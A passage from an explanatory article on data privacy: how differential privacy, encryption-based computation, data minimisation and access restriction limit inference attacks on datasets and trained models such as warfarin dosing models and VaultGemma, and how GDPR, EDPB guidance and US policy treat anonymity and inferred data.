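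The planner found his colleague's 21 sick days by subtracting a total of 40 from one of 61. Suppose the hospital allows an ε of 0.5 for each query, so that *b* is 60. He might now receive totals of 118 and 9, a difference of 109, or 25 and 71, a difference of −46. His result will be wrong by 90 days on average, so he learns almost nothing about her.

The noise also makes the total for the eight women in cardiology useless, but the total for all 200 employees (1,400 days) would be wrong by only about 4% on average. In a hospital ten times as large, the error would be about 0.4%, because the noise depends on how much one person can change the total, not on how many people it covers.

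Statistics about small groups therefore lose more accuracy. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 12,000 patients, but it can make a count of 12 meaningless. Near and Darais warn that differential privacy can create or magnify bias in this way. Yet small groups may also need the most protection. When NIST released the final guidelines in March 2025, co-author Gary Howarth said that such groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise.

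### Why repeated queries use up the guarantee

If the planner could ask for each total 400 times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would cancel most of the error. The difference between his two averages would typically be within about five days of the truth. The system could return the same noisy answer to a repeated question, but he could then ask for many different totals that include his colleague.

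Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the values of ε. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses of one dataset, each with an ε of 0.1, together have an ε of at most 1. The planner's 800 queries would have a total ε of 400. An organisation therefore sets a privacy budget, a maximum total for everything it releases from a dataset, and stops answering when the budget runs out. The budget has to cover everyone who might share answers with each other.

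To answer more questions on the same budget, the hospital has to make each answer less accurate. If it divides a budget of 1 among 100 queries, *b* rises to 3,000, more than twice the sick days of the entire staff. Some variants of differential privacy give a tighter limit on the total privacy loss, so they need less noise when there are many queries. In return, the most common variant allows a small extra probability, δ (delta), beyond the limit that ε sets.

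### What does differential privacy leave unprotected?

Differential privacy does not prevent inferences from population patterns, such as the insurer's inference about Anna from the smoking study. The calculation above excluded such inferences by assuming that the attacker already had everyone else's records. An attacker without those records could revise their beliefs about Anna by more than a factor of exp(ε), because they would also learn about smokers in general.

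Differential privacy also doesn't protect the original records from someone with access to them. Usually, a trusted organisation keeps the exact data and adds noise only to what it releases. An authorised employee can still open a patient's file, and Near and Darais say that a breach of the raw data would completely nullify the guarantee. Differential privacy therefore supplements encryption and access control but can't replace them.

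In a stricter arrangement, called the local model, people add the noise themselves before they send anything. Suppose a surveyor asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4, so the ratio is 3 and ε is about 1.1. The surveyor can still estimate the number of users, but with 10,000 people the estimate will typically be wrong by nearly 100. A trusted organisation that added Laplace noise to the true count could offer the same ε with an average error of about one.

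How much protection a stated ε gives also depends on what counts as one person's data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) points out that a guarantee for each record protects people less if they contribute many records. If a clinic promises an ε of 0.5 for each visit, a patient with 12 visits has a weaker guarantee, with an ε of 6.

### The warfarin trials

Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether differential privacy could protect warfarin patients without harming them. They tried two methods. One added noise during training of the regression model. The other used noisy counts to create an artificial dataset, on which anyone could then train an ordinary model. They made 100 private versions with each method at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100.

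With private regression, an ε of 1 or less kept the attacker from predicting genotypes accurately or doing better on patients from the training data than on others. The artificial datasets leaked significantly more about the VKORC1 gene at every setting, so a low ε alone did not stop the inference.

Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that the general link between a gene and a dose will stay hidden. Private regression probably hid it in this case because the noise made the model less accurate, and therefore less useful to both attackers and doctors.

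The team measured the effect on patients in a simulated clinical trial. They chose patients whose records had not been used in training and set each one's starting dose in three ways: the standard 10 milligrams a day, a dose from the ordinary genetic model and a dose from a private one. Another model predicted how each patient's blood would respond over 90 days, while simulated clinics tested the blood and adjusted the dose. The team then used these results and published medical data to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

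At an ε of 5 or less, dosing with a private model raised the risk of death or other harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard dose. At an ε of 20 or more, there was some evidence that private models were safer than the standard dose, but they gave little privacy. None of the five settings protected both patients' genetic privacy and their health.

The standard dose uses no genetic data, so it reveals none. A clinic that wanted strong privacy would therefore have done better to use the standard dose than a private version of the genetic model.

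This is strong evidence against the models the team tested, but it doesn't prove that private dosing can never work. The patients were simulated, the methods date from 2014 or earlier, and nobody tested a setting between 5 and 20. The training data covered only 2,644 patients, and a larger dataset would need less noise in proportion to its size.

### Can developers train a language model this way?

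Developers usually train neural networks with a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD:

1. Take a batch of training examples, and calculate for each one the change to the model's parameters that would most reduce its error.
2. Shrink any change that is larger than a fixed limit, much as the hospital counts at most 30 sick days per employee.
3. Add up the changes, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the parameters.
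4. Repeat with new batches, keeping track of the total ε.

Larger batches give more accurate updates because the amount of noise doesn't grow with the batch, but they need much more computing. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a Google language model with a billion parameters that they trained this way from the start. Each of its 100,000 updates used about 518,000 passages, and training used 2,048 specialised chips. The team described the model as the largest openly available one of its kind.

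VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. The guarantee is weaker for text that appeared more than once. Some documents could appear up to seven times, and seven copies of a passage would have a combined ε of up to 14.

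Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Training a model normally and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning would take fewer resources, but Sinha and colleagues warn that this protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorised personal details during its initial training, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own notes this way could claim privacy for the notes but not for the whole model.

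Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that language models trained with differential privacy also state more false facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles created after its original training, then asked it to write articles with the same titles. They also tested VaultGemma and an ordinary Gemma model. The table shows the average share of claims that an automatic checker judged correct.

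| Model | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J, private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3, ordinary training | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma, private training, ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |

Private fine-tuning loses only a few points, but ordinary fine-tuning had added only four or five. On the AI articles, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not improve the model. Because the automatic checker was imperfect, human readers checked a sample from the AI articles. Among the better articles, they found support in the original for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's claims at ε = 16.

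Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise makes a private model spread its probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones, rather than simply leave out facts it could not learn. In another experiment, they trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise, at an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all.

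The noise is meant to keep the model from learning a single patient's diagnosis. But it can also keep the model from learning about a rare drug reaction that appears in a few dozen notes, which a hospital may want it to learn.

### Which epsilon is small enough?

Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final guidelines as NIST Special Publication 800-226. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, the guidelines treat any ε under 1 as reasonable, and they expect an ε of 0.1 to protect people strongly in most cases. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and those at the upper end do not always give meaningful protection. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that most practical applications have used unreasonably large values, sometimes above 50, to keep the data useful.

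Howarth told NIST's interviewer that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, propose starting with the harm. An organisation decides how high an attacker's odds may rise, then converts that limit into a value of ε. Suppose a clinic wants to keep an attacker's 10% suspicion from rising above 20%. The odds may rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so the clinic needs an ε of 0.81 or less.

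A single ε can still be hard to interpret, especially for systems that use the variants with δ. The 2020 US census has a published ε of 19.61. In the simple formula, that would allow a single person's odds to rise by a factor of about 330 million, which is hardly a limit at all. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) proposes choosing a false positive rate, α, and reporting the ε that corresponds to the best possible attack at that rate. If *t* is the highest true positive rate that the guarantee allows, this ε is the larger of

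ln(*t* / α) and ln((1 − α) / (1 − *t*)).

For example, if an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members (α = 1%) could find at most 10% of members, the reported figure would be ln 10, or about 2.3. This figure reflects the risk from a realistic attacker better than a worst-case figure does, but the organisation has to state which α it chose.

*A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public list of systems that use differential privacy to help organisations compare such choices.

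### Computing on data that nobody can see

Three kinds of technology let several organisations combine their data without showing it to each other or to a cloud provider. All three hide the inputs from whoever does the computing.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data. In a simplified example, a hospital hides 61 by adding a secret 50 and hides 40 by adding a secret 70. It sends the server 111 and 110, and the server returns their sum, 221. The hospital subtracts its secrets, 120 in all, to get the true total of 101. Real schemes use much stronger encryption and also allow multiplication, so the server can run a whole prediction model.

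Homomorphic encryption can produce ciphertexts far larger than the original data. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) reports that CryptoNets, an early system for recognising handwritten digits, turned a 784-byte picture into about 367.5 megabytes of ciphertext. When the system packed 4,096 pictures together, each took up about 92 kilobytes, still more than 100 times its original size. Samuelson's company promotes a rival method and CryptoNets is old, so these figures show why homomorphic encryption had a reputation for being impractical, but not how much overhead it adds now.

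In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result together without revealing their own data. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 7 and 20 patients with a rare disease and want to know the total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part for hospital A | Part for hospital B | Part for hospital C |
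|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (12 patients) | 5 | 31 | −24 |
| Hospital B (7 patients) | −40 | 18 | 29 |
| Hospital C (20 patients) | 11 | −6 | 15 |
| Sum that each hospital announces | −24 | 43 | 20 |

The three sums add up to 39, the correct total, although no hospital has seen another's number. Real systems choose the parts from a much larger range, so a single part reveals nothing. The hospitals must exchange messages, and the method works only if they don't secretly share what they receive.

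Trusted hardware is usually faster. A special area of a processor decrypts the data and runs an approved program on it, while the rest of the computer and its operator can access only ciphertext. The data's owner has to trust the manufacturer, because a flaw in the chip could expose everything inside it.

None of these technologies limits what the result reveals. If the hospitals repeat their calculation without hospital C, the total falls to 19, and anyone who sees both totals can work out that C has 20 patients. *Binomal DP in MPC* (2024), a draft internet standard, warns that people can compare several totals over similar data to find the value of a specific input. If only two hospitals take part, each can work out the other's number from a single total by subtracting its own.

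The parties can avoid this by adding noise before they reveal the total. Secure computation hides the inputs, and differential privacy, which the noise provides, limits what anyone can infer from the output. However, secure computation requires extra computing, and the noise makes the total less accurate.

### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Near and Darais write that sensitive data must be stored according to best practice "or not stored at all". An electricity company that records a household's use every half hour has 17,520 readings a year. If it records only monthly totals for billing, it has 12, and neither an employee nor a thief can work out from them when the family sleeps. Unlike noise or encryption, recording less data protects people from the company itself.

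It also removes potentially useful information. Without the half-hourly readings, the company can't offer cheaper electricity at night or study how to prevent power cuts.

An organisation that does need detailed data can delete it once it has served its purpose. The theft of a face-template database exposes fewer people if it holds only current customers than if it also includes everyone who left in the past decade. If a search service deletes its logs every day, an intruder can't reconstruct a year of searches from them. The organisation has to delete backups too, since a thief may need only one copy.

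Deleting data doesn't undo earlier releases. An organisation can't withdraw a published total from everyone who has read it, and a model keeps what it learned from a record after the developer deletes the file. Retraining the model without the record removes that record's own effect but leaves the general patterns, which is why Jayaraman and Evans could still identify most of the patients whose records they had removed.

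### Restricting who sees the outputs

An organisation can also release less detail or release it to fewer people. BigML, for example, could have left the path counts out of its downloadable decision trees, because customers did not need them to make predictions. A hospital might give other clinics only black-box access to a model, letting them query it without seeing its parameters.

Query limits help against some attacks much more than others. A limit would stop someone who needs thousands of yes-or-no answers to recover a face template, but the planner needed only two queries. Some defences against model inversion hide or distort the model's confidence scores, but attackers have often adapted to them.

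Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that where privacy and usefulness are fundamentally at odds, any method of releasing the model will fail and "restrictive access control policies may be the best answer". In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery article *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, their colleague Thomas Ristenpart also suggested regulating access to critical models and looking for ways to detect attacks.

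The recommended control covers the model as well as the patient records. If only approved clinics could run the model, an insurer would need to find an insider or break in to use it. The approved clinics could still infer their patients' genes, and doctors elsewhere would lose a tool that might make treatment safer.

*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) concludes that the promise that differential privacy would avoid such restrictions "remains unfulfilled in practice". It quotes a 2014 textbook that promised wide access to confidential data without usage agreements, restricted views or data clean rooms, which are controlled environments for analysing data.

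### Matching protections to attackers

The table uses the five attacker positions from the beginning, and includes the protections for templates, text and encrypted searches from earlier sections.

| Protection | Attacker positions it affects | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Permitted user of queries; permitted user of a model | Less accurate results, especially for small groups; population patterns remain |
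| Homomorphic encryption, multiparty computation and trusted hardware | Observer of an encrypted server; holder of a leaked face template, if the template is encrypted and the key is elsewhere | More computing or trust in a manufacturer; the output reveals as much as before |
| Template protection | Holder of a leaked face template | Some schemes leak or recognise people less reliably |
| Padding and oblivious access | Observer of an encrypted server | More data to transfer; timing may still reveal something |
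| Rewriting text before sharing it | Lawful reader of text | Loses detail; the subject may still identify the writer |
| Collecting less | All five | Nobody can use the missing information for good purposes either |
| Deleting sooner | All five, for anything the organisation has not yet released or lost | Does not recall copies, published totals or trained models |
| Restricting access to outputs | Permitted user of queries; permitted user of a model; lawful reader of text | Fewer people benefit; those who keep access can still make inferences |

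## Does the law treat secure storage as enough?

Encryption and access control help an organisation to meet only one of its duties under EU data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5 sets out principles for the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data:

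- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency. The controller needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, and must tell people what it does with their data.
- Purpose limitation. It may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one.
- Data minimisation. It may hold only what the purpose requires.
- Accuracy. It must correct or erase wrong data.
- Storage limitation. It may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than necessary.
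- Integrity and confidentiality. It must protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.

Only the last of these principles is about security. Article 32 gives the details, suggesting encryption and explicitly requiring confidentiality, integrity and availability. A controller that does all this perfectly must still follow the other principles.

Suppose an electricity company encrypts its customers' half-hourly readings, lets only three analysts see them and has never had a breach. The analysts work out which customers are often awake at night, and the company uses the list to sell advertising for sleeping pills. It collected the readings for billing and told nobody about the new use. The storage is secure, but the company has violated the principles of purpose limitation and transparency, and stronger encryption would not make its conduct lawful.

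Article 25 also requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. By default, they must limit how much data they collect, how far they process it, how long they keep it and who can access it, and access control deals only with the last of these.

Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a controller must normally tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk, unless the stolen data is unintelligible to the thief, for example because it is encrypted. A hospital that lost a column of deterministic ciphertexts could hardly rely on this exception if the thief could tell which patients had died by counting repeated values.

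### When is information personal data?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, from which nobody can be identified. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology. The EU's Court of Justice excludes means that are prohibited by law or need disproportionate effort, if that makes the risk of identification insignificant in reality.

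An inference attack can be one of these means. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that published totals may relate to an individual if a known technique can extract information about that person from them. The attacker doesn't need a name, because distinguishing someone from others well enough to treat that person differently counts as identification. Under this test, the hospital planner's two totals could be personal data about his colleague.

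Whether data counts as anonymous can change as attacks become cheaper, so the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically. Language models have already cut the cost of identifying anonymous writers. The EDPB also advises organisations to consider colleagues, neighbours, rogue employees and criminals as possible attackers where relevant, and not to assume that nobody would want to try. A contract that forbids identification can supplement technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition.

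Poor security can make data personal. In one of the draft's examples, a media company wants to give a public authority data that nobody can link to a person without information on the company's servers. The authority would obey the law against hacking those servers, but foreign criminals might intercept the data and break into the servers, which have outdated protection. The data would therefore not be anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its security before testing the data again.

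The EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymity: the data should not isolate one person's record, allow anyone to link it to other data about that person, or support a "specific and meaningful" inference about them. One way to test an inference is to produce the output twice, with and without the person's record, which is how researchers separate a leak from a guess. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the population and does not violate the criterion. Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further.

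The GDPR can restrict how someone uses a population pattern even where it doesn't restrict the dataset the pattern came from. For example, a bank might learn from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and then classify a new applicant as high-risk. The applicant was never in the records, so the inference does not make the records personal data. But the prediction about the applicant is personal data, and the bank needs a legal ground for making it.

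Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A low average risk would not be enough if a few people with unusual records remained exposed. Francis and Wagner's measure, by contrast, gives such small groups little weight.

The EDPB's consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

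### A trained model

In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", as quoted by Varytimidou in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. Regulators have to examine each model separately. To show that a model is anonymous, its developer needs evidence that the likelihood of anyone extracting, directly from the model or through queries, training data about a person is insignificant.

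Slides from the EDPB (2025) list attacks that the developer should test against, including attribute inference, membership inference, model inversion and the regurgitation of training text. If Jebreel and colleagues are right that membership inference is a weak threat in practice, many predictive models should pass the membership inference test.

The decision trees on BigML would probably not count as anonymous if they came with path counts, which exposed the training respondents' own answers. The warfarin model is harder to judge, because the regulator would have to decide whether the three-point gap between training patients and others was insignificant. A face classifier that names the people it was trained on is unlikely to qualify, because under the Opinion, models designed to provide information about people in their training data are not anonymous.

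Anyone who runs a model that is not anonymous needs a legal ground and must follow the other GDPR principles, even if the original photographs are stored securely. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model itself. The Opinion adds that unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of an anonymous model's later use, as long as that use involves no personal data. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous, and regulators need good attacks to check the claim.

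### A pseudonymised record

A pseudonymised record has a code in place of a name, and someone keeps the key that links the two. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), usually known as *EDPS v SRB*, concerned such records. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments about compensation. It sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes that only the SRB could match to names, but had not told the commenters that Deloitte might receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that this broke the SRB's duty to inform people.

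According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court ruled that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, and that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient without the key. But it also ruled that the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, so the SRB could not avoid that duty by arguing that Deloitte was unable to identify anyone.

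The same record can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. MLex reports that the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, described regulators' earlier approach to pseudonymised data as "absolute" and said the ruling was changing it. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, an independent research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital may assess from its own point of view whether they are personal data. But if an agency analyses a shop's customer records on the shop's instructions, any records that are personal data for the shop are also personal data for the agency.

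Removing the key isn't necessarily enough for the institute either, because it may have other ways to identify people. If it received DNA embeddings, for example, it might be able to use an attack like that of Kreuer and colleagues. Free-text comments carry a similar risk.

### A face template

A face template is personal data for the company that stores it under a user's name. It would usually be personal data even without the name, because the company uses it to distinguish that person from everyone else. The GDPR applies even if no attacker reconstructs the face from the template.

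Templates used to identify people also get extra protection. Article 9 bars organisations from processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. A template made from a photograph for face recognition is covered, although the photograph itself is not automatically covered. A company that replaces photographs with templates therefore takes on stricter legal duties, even though it holds less visual detail.

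Template inversion matters more for what the company must do after a theft, because the company could not reasonably claim that unprotected templates were unintelligible to the thief.

### Is an inferred fact sensitive data?

The special categories also include health, genetic data, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. The goal of many inference attacks is to discover these facts from data that looks ordinary.

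In August 2022, the Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing data from which people can deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Article 9 of the GDPR does not list names as sensitive data, but readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

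Two later rulings extended this reasoning. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In 2024, in case C-21/23, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though customers may be buying them for someone else. An inference can therefore be sensitive even if it is uncertain. For example, a shop that predicts a customer's pregnancy from her purchases is likely to be processing health data, even if she isn't pregnant.

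A broad reading of these rulings could make almost any database sensitive. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, and a canteen order may suggest religion. None of the three rulings sets a minimum probability, so it is unclear how weak a clue can be before Article 9 stops applying. The electricity company's list of poor sleepers is an easier case than the raw readings, because the company made the inference and acted on it.

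### Will the definition of personal data change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a narrower test for personal data to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

This last part would make the biggest difference to inference attacks. Suppose a research institute can't identify the patients in its coded records but is likely to pass the records to a data company that might be able to. The EDPB's draft treats the records as personal data for that transfer and for the data company, and indirectly for the institute as well. Under the Commission's wording, the data company's ability to identify the patients would not by itself make the GDPR apply to the institute.

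Supporters say the change would give businesses legal certainty and follow the Court's approach. According to an article in the National Law Review, the Court had already rejected the idea that pseudonymised data is personal "in all cases and for every person" in *EDPS v SRB*. When the Council, which represents the member states, prepared to drop the new definition, D9+ business federations (2026) from 11 countries objected that the definition was one of the package's most important simplifications.

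The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the proposal, saying it contradicted the Court's case law and would "significantly narrow" the concept of personal data. The proposal's supporters are right that the Court considers what each organisation can do. But the regulators have the better argument about later recipients, because the EDPB's view of such transfers relies on passages in the same judgment. Someone else also often holds the auxiliary information, so a test applied to one organisation at a time could miss the attacker most likely to succeed.

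The Council of the EU has sided with the regulators on this point. Its April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the existing definition and proposed that the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the approach for leaving reform to the authorities that had interpreted the GDPR so broadly.

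EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. It keeps the current definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament should agree its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading Parliament's work, also opposes changing the definition, according to Tar (2026) in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

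The proposed definition is not law and has lost much of its support, but opponents still object to other parts of the package. On the package's first anniversary, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies called on lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

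### The US federal approach

US federal policy also treats security and privacy as separate disciplines that are closely related and need coordination. This policy is set out in Circular A-130, which tells federal agencies how to manage information and which the White House budget office revised in 2016. A security team's approval is not enough for a system that handles personal information, because the agency's senior privacy official also reviews the system before the agency authorises its use.

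The circular's definition of personally identifiable information also accounts for inference, because it includes information that can identify someone when combined with other information. The circular warns that data can become identifiable when more information becomes available, so an agency has to reassess datasets it once judged harmless.

The NIST Privacy Framework gives organisations a voluntary method for managing privacy risk. Version 1.0, from 2020, states, as NISTIR 8062 did earlier, that managing cybersecurity risk is not enough to protect privacy. The draft of version 1.1, which NIST published for comment in April 2025, adds a discussion of AI and lists data reconstruction and membership inference among the privacy risks.

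The NIST framework starts from the problems that data processing may cause people, so an organisation doesn't first have to decide whether a model is personal data. This matters for models like the one Jayaraman and Evans trained with differential privacy, which exposed patients' ethnicity mainly through population patterns. Under the EDPB's draft, such an inference would probably not make the model personal data, but an organisation using the NIST framework could still count it as a privacy risk. The framework is voluntary, though, so the organisation could also do nothing about the risk.
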